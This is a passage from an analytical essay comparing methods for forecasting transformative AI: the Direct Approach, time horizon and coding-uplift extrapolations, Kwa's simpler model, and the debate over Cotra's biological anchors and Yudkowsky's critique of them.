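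*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) finds that point with an imitation test, a method that became known as the Direct Approach. A judge reads a text one token at a time (a token averages about three quarters of a word) and tries to work out whether a model or a human expert wrote it. The better the model predicts human text, the more tokens the judge needs. If the judge needs more tokens than a scientific paper contains, the model can write papers that the judge can't tell from a scientist's.

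The method assumes that a model nobody can distinguish from an expert is at least as competent as the expert, because any defect in its work would reveal the difference. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play superb Go in a style nobody would mistake for a human's. Copying people is therefore one way to reach their level, but other ways may need less compute, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound on training compute.

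The link to the scaling law comes from statistics. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely each next token is under the model and under human authorship. Each token shifts the odds a little, and the average shift equals the gap between the model's error and the floor. For a judge who stops at 90 percent confidence, the expected number of tokens is about

$$k \approx s \times \frac{1.76}{L(C) - L_\infty}$$

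The 1.76 follows from the 90 percent, and $s$ is a "slowdown factor", which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. The derivation assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, which Barnett and Besiroglu concede isn't true.

$L(C)$ comes from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 with their language model Chinchilla. Under this law, the gap shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.154}$ if the developer splits compute optimally between model size and data. Text ten times as long then requires about three million times the compute.

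Chinchilla took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Putting the law's constants into the formula, an ideal judge would need only about 8 tokens to spot it, and a human judge with a slowdown factor of 50 would need about 400, or a few paragraphs. Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens, which is 14 times as long. The compute must rise by a factor of $14^{6.5}$, or about 30 million, so the requirement is around $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Other slowdown factors give very different answers:

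| Slowdown factor | Text a human judge needs to spot Chinchilla | Compute requirement for a 5,600-token paper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 tokens | $6 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP |
| 50 | 400 tokens | $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP |
| 250 | 2,000 tokens | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |

Nobody had measured the slowdown factor when Epoch AI built a forecast on this method, so its staff guessed in an internal poll. The median was 53, with 15 percent of the probability below 10 and 15 percent above 290. They also guessed how long the text has to be, with 80 percent of the probability between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. Barnett judged for himself over what length Chinchilla could reason coherently, then followed the matching curve upward. That gave him a central estimate of $10^{30}$ to $10^{35}$ FLOP, with $10^{40}$ as a hard upper bound.

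He criticizes Cotra partly because her distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, but his isn't obviously better. Because the exponent is so small, the range between the two slowdown factors, 10 and 290, corresponds to nearly ten orders of magnitude in compute, and that doesn't include uncertainty about the length of the text or the scaling law itself. With errors that large, the weighting formula above wouldn't give the Direct Approach enough weight to displace the brain estimates.

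It has a different advantage in that people can test it. To measure the slowdown factor, Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure of its source, with rewards for speed and good calibration. One could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare its upper bound with the compute those games actually took. Cotra's anchors give a figure only for the final milestone, so no one can check them against earlier ones.

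Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he suspected that existing forecasting models were even worse. His main worry was that forecasters may be able to infer little about what a model can do from its prediction error, and might need to use benchmark scores instead. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) have since found that predicting benchmark accuracy directly from training compute extrapolates better than a two-stage procedure that predicts a proxy first.

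A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* raised a more basic objection, which is that an important scientific paper goes beyond all the papers before it, so a model that imitates existing papers perfectly may only have learned to rehash what scientists already know. Barnett responded to the reader's criticisms as a whole, saying that he mostly agreed with them but found none devastating because he was only trying to improve on Cotra's anchors. I think this objection is more serious than he allows, because it casts doubt on inferring competence from imitation in the very task he chose.

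Epoch AI's forecast also has to turn an upper bound into a central estimate. It takes the number of orders of magnitude by which the requirement exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, and multiplies it by five sevenths, so a requirement of $10^{35}$ FLOP becomes about $10^{32}$. Like Cotra's calculation, the rest of the forecast projects spending, hardware and algorithms. In May 2023 the default settings gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI. Epoch AI then added the shrinkage and revised its growth rates for investment and algorithms, while keeping the same scaling law, and the median became 2029, with 10% of the probability after 2084.

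### From time horizon to a compute requirement

The AI Futures Model has an axis much closer to paid work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines the model's first milestone, the Automated Coder, as a system that, if placed in an AI company today and given 5 percent of its compute, would get as much coding done by itself as all the company's human coders would without AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors considered brain anchors for the requirement, and they say the older brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. They chose benchmarks because they believe that, as of 2025, extrapolating AI performance gives better evidence about the requirement than comparing AI with the brain. They consider METR's time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable systems. They also say that benchmark trends sometimes break and that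 benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world ability. So by their own account they have replaced a distant proxy with a closer one, which is less than step 1 of the argument requires.

METR plots time horizons against release dates, but the model relates them to effective compute. To convert dates to effective compute, the modellers simulate a history in which only people do AI research and read off the effective compute at each date. They then plot horizons against effective compute and extend the line to the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs. The effective compute at that point is the model's requirement for an Automated Coder.

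A separate curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It has to fit the estimated speedup that programmers get from AI today, and it reaches 100 percent at the requirement. As the simulation runs, AI takes over more of the coding, research goes faster, and better algorithms raise effective compute further. Meanwhile, growth in chips and staff may slow. The modellers run the simulation many times with different parameter values to get a distribution of dates.

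The model uses the time horizon for nothing else, and a brain anchor could replace it. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE already combined a brain-based requirement with research automation. A reader of Barnett's essay made the opposite substitution, putting Barnett's figures of $10^{30}$ and $10^{35}$ FLOP into Davidson's model in place of the brain-based requirement, and got dates from 2029 to 2044.

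### A horizon extrapolation, worked through

Without any of this machinery, a forecaster can extend the horizon against the calendar. Take the 50 percent horizon of 2.5 hours that the best AI systems reached in 2025, and date it to the end of that year. For the target, choose a working year of 2,000 hours. The number of doublings is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{2000}{2.5} = \log_2 800 \approx 9.6$$

At four months per doubling that takes 39 months, and at seven months it takes 67. The table adds a shorter and a longer target because Kokotajlo is unsure whether a month would be enough or whether the milestone requires a hundred years.

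| Target horizon | Doublings | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 6.0 | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.6 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 16.3 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2035 |

If the horizon were 10 hours on the same starting date, the trend would need two fewer doublings, which would shorten the timeline by 8 to 14 months. Requiring 80 percent reliability would lengthen it. The horizon at that reliability was only 20 to 30 minutes in 2025, so the trend would need between two and three more doublings if it rises at the same rate.

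*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's series began with models from 2019, so the rule supports extrapolating it to about 2031. The last date in the table is well after that.

Their model departs from the straight line partly because they expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, even without any help from research automation. If AI systems will someday outperform people on tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some finite date, and a steady exponential never does. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

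$$4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + \dots = \frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40 \text{ months}$$

The 10 percent figure is invented, and the model applies the effect to effective compute instead of calendar time, but the example shows why the choice of curve matters. When Kokotajlo switched his own version to a pure exponential, the predicted date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. An exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

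He doubts that the recent speedup is the start of such a curve. Progress on other benchmarks sped up too. A simpler explanation is that from 2024 companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They can't keep expanding it at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute.

Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that the parameter for this curvature could by itself move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That range is wider than the thirteen-year shift in Cotra's median from Astral Codex Ten's changes. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the parameter reliably. A forecast based on a measured trend can evidently be as sensitive to one unmeasured number as a forecast based on the brain.

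The measurements may also stop. Longer tasks cost METR more to build, and it has to pay skilled people to do them for comparison. In December 2025 Kokotajlo feared that METR would have more or less given up by 2027. Other tests have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of the scale on leading benchmarks within two years of release.

### Forecasting without the time horizon

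Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and uses neither the brain nor the time horizon. Its central quantity is the share $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve with effective compute $E$:

$$\ln \frac{f}{1-f} = v \,(\ln E - \ln E_{\text{half}})$$

$E_{\text{half}}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ is how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Kwa puts $f$, the share of tasks AI can do, between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, and $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoints of both ranges, going from 37.5 to 99 percent takes about a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. In his model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve fivefold, so effective compute grows thirteenfold. At that constant rate, AI would reach 99 percent in 5.7 years, in late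 2031.

His full simulation, in which automation speeds up research and further improvements become harder to find, has a median of 2032. He describes the parameter values as basically educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around, and the exercise took about 15 hours. METR would get firmer values for $f$ from controlled trials of how much AI speeds up researchers, and for $v$ from repeating those trials over several years.

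In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved in the same direction. It kept the time horizon but added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to one and people disagreed strongly about the trend's curvature. The project now gives the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the project extrapolates uplift minus 1.

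Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The simple version of the forecast is then

$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from August 2026, that is May 2028. If the milestone required an uplift of 32, the full model's median, the date would move by less than four months. By comparison, raising the target horizon in the table above from a month to a hundred years adds more than three years, even at the faster rate.

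The present value of uplift is harder to establish. A METR study found speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought the result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, employees estimated an average speedup of 4x, which may well be too high. The same calculation gives 33 months if the true figure is 1.2x and 13 months if it is 4x. Uplift is an attractive axis because it measures almost exactly what the milestone is about, but nobody has a reliable series of uplift measurements yet.

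The other addition is revenue. The modellers fit the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its models' general capability, which they can measure with either effective compute or Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on that index. They extend the curve to the revenue they expect of a company that has just built an Automated Coder, and that figure is again a guess. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for its customers, which have little to do with whether its models can code.

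All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He guessed the parameters without working out the dates first. But all the guesses came from one person with a settled view, and the authors concede that they may have leaned toward confirming what they already believed. The three methods also use the same projections of compute and research automation, so an error in those projections would shift all three dates together.

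## The view that brain comparisons never were good evidence

Some critics think measured trends took nothing away from the brain estimates, which had told forecasters little to begin with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the field of AI alignment, wrote the best-known version of this view as an imaginary argument between himself, Moravec, Open Philanthropy and a few others. Yudkowsky says the date of human-level AI depends on three things: the computing power available in a given year, $H(t)$; what people know by then about building minds, $K(t)$; and the computing power that builders with that knowledge need, $R(K)$. In symbols, the date is the first year in which

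$$H(t) \ge R(K(t))$$

Moravec had a good graph of available computing power, $H$, but nobody could graph knowledge of how to build AI, $K$, or knew the function $R$, which gives the computing power required at each level of knowledge. Without both $K$ and $R$, he could not reliably predict a date. The brain supplies only one value of $R$, the computing power required by a mind that natural selection built with no knowledge and by methods no engineer would copy.

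Yudkowsky's cautionary example is Moravec, who he says predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Supercomputers reached the relevant speed in 2008, and no such AI appeared. Readers who checked Moravec's book found that he predicted only the hardware by 2010, in a $10 million machine, and put human equivalence some forty years away, around 2028. The example is therefore weaker than the essay suggests, but the argument about the two unknown curves doesn't depend on it.

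### Watts and FLOP

Yudkowsky thinks that expecting human-level AI when computers match the brain's computation is no more justified than expecting it when they match the brain's 20 watts of power. People can see that the energy comparison fails because they know how differently cells and chips use energy. They don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will use it, so he thinks they can't use the brain's computation to predict when that AI will arrive.

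He is also confident that a machine could manage with less computation than the brain. Neurons are noisy and fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do in parallel much of what a chip can do in sequence, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one more easily than the reverse. He adds that the brain's computation uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires. But by his own analogy, we shouldn't be able to infer from its energy use how many operations the brain wastes.

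Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered the analogy in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). As Astral Codex Ten quotes him, he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it were now approaching the brain's power use just as machines learned to see and recognise speech, and if insect-like abilities had appeared at about insect levels of power. He thinks computation is the better measure because it does have properties like these.

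The first of those conditions is a good reason to plot AI skill against compute, but people who extrapolate capability trends need it too, and it doesn't show where human level lies on the compute axis. The insect comparison matters most for locating human level, and it is the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky points out that if computing power were the main obstacle, supercomputers should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders.

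Christiano compared evolved and designed systems for Cotra's report, and his estimates of the gap between them span five orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten notes that the gaps also change with time, since solar panels did several orders of magnitude worse a few decades ago. Christiano's range is wide, equal to about thirteen years at Cotra's growth rates, but it still narrows the possibilities considerably.

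### How far a new method can move the requirement

Cotra allows for better algorithms by assuming the compute requirement halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that researchers will find some other way to build AI, with a different compute requirement, rather than train her brain-sized network with a little less compute each year.

To show the problem, he applies her assumption to the past. It implies that a researcher with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the compute should have been able to reproduce any result of 2021. But in 2006 people could train neural networks only a few layers deep. The team that won a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because there was no standard way to improve a single model by giving it far more compute.

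Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both sides, replied that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the labour that goes into AI has grown by only a few. He said researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with, so he would still give hardware the most attention in a forecast. Christiano offered chess as a test. Modern software would have let a competitor win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while the saving from modern hardware would have been far more than a thousandfold.

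But he noted that the result reverses if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs basically can't reach it by running on bigger machines. Cotra's method is closer to this second case. It estimates how much computation a future level of ability would take with the methods of 2020, then reduces that figure to account for progress. If AI behaves like chess, the figure before the reduction could be enormous or meaningless.

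Mark Xu, another participant, tried to save the smooth trend by suggesting that each method improves with compute over a limited range and then levels off, and that new methods mainly extend the range. Progress would then follow compute as long as somebody found the next method in time. Vanessa Kosoy asked why the relation between compute and performance should stay smooth across very different methods. She also thought Xu's idea didn't support the neural network anchors, since the methods of 2020 might level off before anyone scaled them to the size of a brain, and their successors might need quite different amounts of compute. Her second point seems right to me, because Xu's idea makes progress in general more predictable but doesn't help predict what a brain-sized network can do.

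### Why the dates might still be too late

Yudkowsky argues both that brain anchors are a worthless method and that the dates they give are too late. The imaginary Open Philanthropy in his essay objects that it is odd to say both. Yudkowsky concedes that these are separate claims, and he bases the second on his own picture of AI research. He declines to name a median year but admits that he behaves like someone whose median is well before 2050.

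His reason is that knowledge accumulates. A forecaster can estimate the computation needed only for methods people know today, while researchers have every incentive to find methods that need less. For readers who insist on biology, he proposes a scale between two anchors he considers bad, the computation evolution used, which he puts at $10^{43}$ operations, and the computation of one brain. He says gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error, has already lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, to $10^{33}$. That is the middle of Cotra's range, and he expects the requirement to keep falling toward the computation of one brain.

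A further drop of nine orders of magnitude would bring the requirement to $10^{24}$, the lifetime anchor. Nine orders take about 24 years to cover at Cotra's growth rates, so even part of that drop would change her forecast a great deal. Her model can't represent such a drop because it limits how far algorithmic progress can lower the requirement.

The scale could also mislead in the other direction. Moravec's estimate was too low because he left out training, and the next method might also need something that nobody counts today. Forecasters can rely on falling costs only if the current method would eventually work, and Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't. In 2021 he expected systems built like GPT-3 to level off not far above it. Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky's essay overstated the chance that a new approach would displace deep learning by 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026),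 Scott Alexander finds that nothing has displaced it so far.

The essay also mocks Cotra's date for obeying "Platt's law", a joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Barnett tested the law on a collection of past forecasts and got a poor fit. The fit improved when he dropped forecasts for dates after 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, and the median forecast was then for 25 years ahead. Even a perfect fit would be evidence only about forecasters' habits, and would not show that those habits had affected Cotra's numbers.

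### A lifetime or all of evolution

A forecaster who accepts that biology is relevant still has to choose which quantity to use, and Cotra's estimates range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{41}$ FLOP. The person whose question set off the online debate thought a single brain's computing capacity was irrelevant, because evolution used far more computation than that to produce brains. By that reasoning, even $10^{41}$ FLOP is too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment.

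One commenter guessed at the computation needed to simulate the environment by assigning one graphics card to each human-sized creature. Ten billion cards at $5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s provide $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP/s, about half of what Cotra allows for all nervous systems together. Nearly all of Cotra's $10^{20}$ animals are nematodes, however, and if each of those also needed a card, the total would be ten billion times larger. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the environment has to be simulated for each worm.

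People who preferred the lifetime figure argued, among other things, that evolution contributed little information. The genome holds about a gigabyte, and one participant estimated that less than a tenth of that matters to the mind, because much of it is parasitic DNA, much of it varies at random, and the brain seems to use only about a quarter of the active genes. The same participant estimated that a person learns one or a few gigabytes in a lifetime, so most of the mind would come from learning.

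These figures are sizes, though, and a forecaster needs to know how much computation is required. A 16-byte encryption key takes up less than a line of text, but finding it by trial and error can take $3 \times 10^{38}$ guesses. Evolution is more efficient than trial and error of that kind, but we still can't tell from a genome's length how much search it took to find. A small genetic inheritance can also determine how much a learner gets out of experience. For example, a chimpanzee raised in a human home hears much the same speech as a child but never learns to talk.

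Another reason was that most of what evolution discovered is gone. All mammals descend from one small burrowing animal of the Permian period, whose many rivals died out along with whatever was new in them. This is true, but failures still count toward the total effort of a search. A laboratory that throws away 999 of its 1,000 designs has still spent money on all of them. The losses show that natural selection is wasteful, which is a reason to expect engineers to need much less than $10^{41}$ FLOP, but they don't show that a lifetime's worth of computation is enough.

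Trained AI systems also resemble brains, which is some evidence for the comparison. Researchers can translate some concepts between brain scans and the inner layers of a language model with a simple linear function, and image networks develop features much like those of neurons in the visual cortex. But the person who raised this point added that brains and AI systems learn differently, and the question here is how much computation learning takes.

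AI developers don't have the ready-made design that the lifetime anchor assumes, but they needn't search for one as blindly as evolution did. The compute they need could fall anywhere between the lifetime and evolution anchors, or outside them. Lin, in *Biological Anchors external review*, points out that nobody can specify a set of designs that contains a suitable one and is practical to search, so even the evolution anchor may not be an upper bound.

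Yudkowsky's side has the stronger argument here, since biology offers a range of seventeen orders of magnitude and no principle for choosing within it. Still, the choice affected Cotra's date less than one would expect. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the estimates barely change if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. That stability comes from the weights she chose, so it isn't evidence that the middle of the range is right.

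### How a better scaling law raised the requirement

The scaling law published with Chinchilla showed that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little data, and that they could get the same performance with less compute. In Cotra's framework, however, the discovery raised the compute requirement.

GPT-3 shows how this can happen. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is 20 tokens per parameter.

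| What the forecaster holds fixed | What changes after Chinchilla | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's prediction error | A smaller model learns from more data | Falls to about a third, by the fitted scaling law |
| GPT-3's size | The same model should get 3.5 trillion tokens | Rises about twelvefold |

Cotra holds model size fixed because her report derives it from the brain's computation. She explained that a model of that size needs more data under the new scaling law than she had thought, which raises $D$ in the formula $C = F \times H \times D$.

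One reader found this update baffling, arguing that the old scaling law was still correct, though wasteful, and people could still train models the old way, so a better law should only make the predicted date earlier. Another reader replied that the update makes sense if the brain gets roughly the optimal amount of training for its size. Human ability is then the level a brain-sized network reaches with optimal data, and Chinchilla showed that the optimal amount is larger than previously thought, which raises the estimated training requirement. If the target is instead a fixed level of performance, the discovery lowers the requirement.

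That assumption is hard to believe. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with Cotra's $10^{15}$ parameters needs $2 \times 10^{16}$ tokens. A person would have to take in the equivalent of 20 million tokens every second over the $10^9$ seconds of the lifetime anchor. The first reader similarly argued that evolution worked under tight limits on brain size and data, and that one can estimate a person's data directly instead of inferring it from a scaling law.

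This shows that Cotra's target is a well-trained network of a certain size, which she simply assumes would perform like a person. It doesn't prove that the brain's size is uninformative. She didn't let the result decide her overall view, since by 2022 she had moved her median earlier, to about 2040.

### The growth rates do much of the work

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model rests mostly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, will continue, more than on the anchors themselves. If the price falls for long enough, somebody can eventually afford the computing that any of the anchors requires, including a rerun of evolution.

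He varied how much further hardware would improve. If it stops improving, leaving only better algorithms and larger budgets, the model gives transformative AI a 34 percent probability. An improvement of about 900-fold raises this to 52 percent, and a further 10,000-fold raises it to 78 percent, close to Cotra's figure of almost 80 percent for 2100. A defender of the report answered that a model should behave this way if it spreads the compute requirement over some twenty orders of magnitude. A 1,000-fold increase in compute covers about three twentieths of that range.

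I think anyone who gives that answer concedes much of the objection. If every order of magnitude adds about 6 percentage points, anywhere in the range, the brain has little influence on the shape of the forecast, and the growth rate determines how quickly the probability rises. The probability rises by a little over 2 points a year at Cotra's 2.4-fold annual growth, and would rise by about 7 at fifteenfold growth.

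Alexander never fully understood the complaint about Moore's law, which he sees as one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. But a reader of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gave a specific reason to doubt that assumption. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles only about every 25. At those rates, a leading factory would cost about 2 percent of annual world output by 2052, Cotra's median date, and 100 percent by around 2080.

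Nostalgebraist's stronger criticism, made almost in passing, concerns Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She based it mainly on one paper about image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown (2020), which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because transformative AI seemed a harder target, and she acknowledged spending less time on this component than on any other. The estimate later proved to be her most damaging error. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that accounting for uncertainty in parameters like this would make her final distribution much wider, perhaps too wide to narrow anyone's views by much.

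None of this counts specifically against the brain, since a trend-based forecast that projects effective compute depends on the same growth rates.

### Poor evidence and the best available

Yudkowsky returned to the subject around December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The post adds no new argument against the method, but he believes that Cotra's thirty-year median guided Open Philanthropy's funding at the expense of people who expected AI sooner. He asks insiders whether anyone with shorter timelines controlled substantial money before ChatGPT appeared. He doesn't accept the 10 percent chance of AI by 2036 as a defence, and compares it to an expert on a sinking ship granting a 10 percent chance that it goes down within the week.

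A researcher who had worked at a group funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that thirty years was a fair summary of its view in 2020, but doubted that this had changed many technical grants, because funders tend to act on the possibility of short timelines anyway, since their money can do more if timelines are short.

The same researcher called brain anchors the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others. They described the reasoning as "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense", since it assumes that the gap between evolved and engineered things is about the same in very different fields, and the main support for that assumption is an eight-page document. The researcher would trust the method more if somebody did four things, all of which are possible before human-level AI exists: settle which quantities to compare, explain why brain size should correspond to network size,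 add more examples, and check whether the gaps looked the same in 1950 or 2000.

Another commenter asked how much anyone should change their forecast because of an argument that is crazy but the best available. The commenter thought a clearly worked-out hypothesis that is probably false should hardly change it. The researcher replied that brain anchors weren't that unlikely to be right, and that someone who starts with almost no opinion can reasonably change their forecast a lot on weak evidence.

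The weighting formula used earlier can give a very poor estimate a large share of a forecast if the only alternative is equally poor. Brain anchors could therefore have been poor evidence in 2020 and still worth using, but they couldn't justify much confidence in the resulting date.

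## The view that the brain still informs forecasts

A forecaster can accept most of Yudkowsky's criticism and still use the brain for something more modest than setting a date. Karnofsky uses Cotra's anchors to limit the range of dates that a forecaster can reasonably defend. Kokotajlo treats the brain as proof that general intelligence can run and learn with a known amount of resources. Others keep the brain figures as a fallback in case current methods stall and their trends stop being useful. These claims rest on different evidence, so one may be right even if another is wrong.

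### Dates that would be surprising

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's report. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error in one enormous training run. He expects narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and take on broader work until some combination of them can automate enough research. He also thinks compute probably isn't the only obstacle. He doesn't read Cotra's median as the most likely year for transformative AI because her model leaves out known factors, whereas a climate model is meant to include every major factor and so can predict a particular temperature.

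He relies instead on the top of her range. The table shows what would be affordable by three dates under her projections, and the probability of transformative AI that he gives for each date.

| By | What somebody could afford | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | Enough compute under the smaller anchors | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | Training a model ten times the size of the brain on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once | 50% | 25% to 75% |
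| 2100 | As many computations as all animals in history performed | About 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 to 90% |

He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would call that a 60 or 65 percent probability, but he gives a lower number here because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict something so dramatic.

Neither the long-horizon anchor nor the evolution anchor is a strict upper bound, because a developer with the compute each one specifies might still be unable to produce the ability in question. The long-horizon anchor assumes that a very large network, trained in the ordinary way, would learn what people learn if it got enough practice at long tasks. Karnofsky acknowledges that giving an AI a huge number of tries at such tasks may be prohibitively difficult. The evolution anchor assumes a suitable environment and a set of designs worth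 searching, which was Lin's objection, though it doesn't assume that a particular kind of network will work. Karnofsky answers that 2060 was forty years away, about as long as had passed since Apple released the IIe computer, and that people can solve many other problems in forty years if compute is plentiful.

That answer gets weaker if compute grows faster than Cotra expected. At her 2.4-fold annual growth, effective compute takes 26 years to rise from $10^{26}$ to $10^{36}$ FLOP. At fifteenfold growth it takes eight and a half years, which leaves much less time to collect data and build training environments. A forecaster who simply makes Karnofsky's dates earlier to match the new growth rate therefore loses the half of his argument that depends on having that time.

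A bound adds more to a measured trend when the trend is less precise. Suppose a trend gives a median requirement of $10^{31}$ FLOP, with errors that follow a bell curve in orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation is two orders, less than 1 percent of the probability lies above $10^{36}$, and ruling that part out changes almost nothing. If it is five orders, which is about as imprecise as the Direct Approach, 16 percent lies above $10^{36}$. Ruling that out lowers the median by one order, or ten months at fifteenfold growth. It affects the latest dates more, lowering the 95th percentile from about $10^{39}$ to $10^{35}$ FLOP, a difference of more than three years at fifteenfold growth and more than ten at Cotra's rate.

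An upper bound at the evolution anchor, $10^{41}$, would lower the same median by only a seventh of an order of magnitude, or about six weeks. So the most plausible upper bound among the anchors is nearly useless to anyone with even a poor trend to extrapolate. The long-horizon anchor would help more, but it depends on a stronger assumption.

### Birds and planes

Kokotajlo criticises arguments that human-level AI must be far away because the brain has some remarkable property that nobody knows how to build into a machine. The property may be the brain's complexity, its efficiency, or the fact that nobody understands it. He replies that evolution usually produces intricate and efficient designs, even where a crude one would serve human purposes almost as well or better. Brains would look the way they do even if a simple network ten times their size were enough for transformative AI.

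The brain's intricacy is evidence that AI is hard only to the extent that evolution is more likely to produce an intricate brain if AI is hard than if a crude design would suffice. Suppose evolution would certainly produce an intricate brain if AI is hard, and would do so 95 percent of the time if a crude design is enough. A forecaster who began with a 50 percent chance that a crude design is enough should lower it to 49 percent after learning that the brain is intricate. The 95 percent is invented, but anyone who wants a larger change has to argue that evolution often leaves things simple when it can.

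Kokotajlo's main example is flight. Before aeroplanes, a sceptic could have pointed out that nobody knew how birds stay up for so long without flapping their wings, but that gap in knowledge was a poor guide to when people would fly. A forecaster could have done fairly well by comparing the power-to-weight ratios of engines and birds. For AI, he suggests that the corresponding milestone is the computation of one human brain over one human lifetime.

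His case against using intricacy as evidence is stronger than his case for that milestone. A forecaster who uses the milestone has to believe that compute limits AI the way engine power limited flight, and one favourable example isn't enough to establish that. One reader asked whether other machines that copy living things also appeared when one key quantity reached nature's level, or whether their timing was more random and depended on individual insights. The reader suggested boats and fish but had trouble finding good comparisons. Other candidates are cameras and eyes, or solar panels and leaves. Christiano's comparisons of this kind gave gaps that differed by up to five orders of magnitude.

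A sceptic can repair the argument from a remarkable property of the brain by showing that AI needs the property and won't gain it quickly once everything else is in place. The best candidate is learning from little data, since people become competent on far less text than a language model reads. One reader, whose timelines were close to Cotra's, accepted the comparison with birds but still preferred scaling laws to the lifetime anchor. This reader thought that evolution has built prior knowledge into the brain that engineers will struggle to supply, and that a machine without it needs more data and therefore more compute.

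Kokotajlo conceded that this made the opposing case stronger than he had realised. An AI that arrives soon can't learn inefficiently, even if transformative AI in general can, because nobody will have the compute for it. But he doubted that the scaling laws settle the matter. They describe how much data makes the best use of a given amount of compute, whereas a forecaster needs to know how much data makes a model useful. He suggested that a network with $10^{13}$ parameters might be useful after $10^{13}$ examples, in which case nobody would need one a hundred times as large, trained on a hundred times as much data.

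He also questioned whether the brain shows the best balance between size and experience. A longer childhood gives an animal more time to learn but also more chances to die before it reproduces, which creates evolutionary pressure to keep childhood short for reasons unrelated to computation. His critic answered that competing pressures shape every organ, and that Cotra's comparisons of evolved and engineered things already include them. That reply is fair for the average organ, but it doesn't show that the brain is an average case, and the length of childhood directly affects the lifetime anchor.

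Kokotajlo and his critic also compared results from Cotra's spreadsheet. With all the weight on the short-horizon anchor, Kokotajlo's version gave a median of 2031 and his critic's gave 2041. Both had changed other settings, so people who agree about the horizon can still get medians a decade apart.

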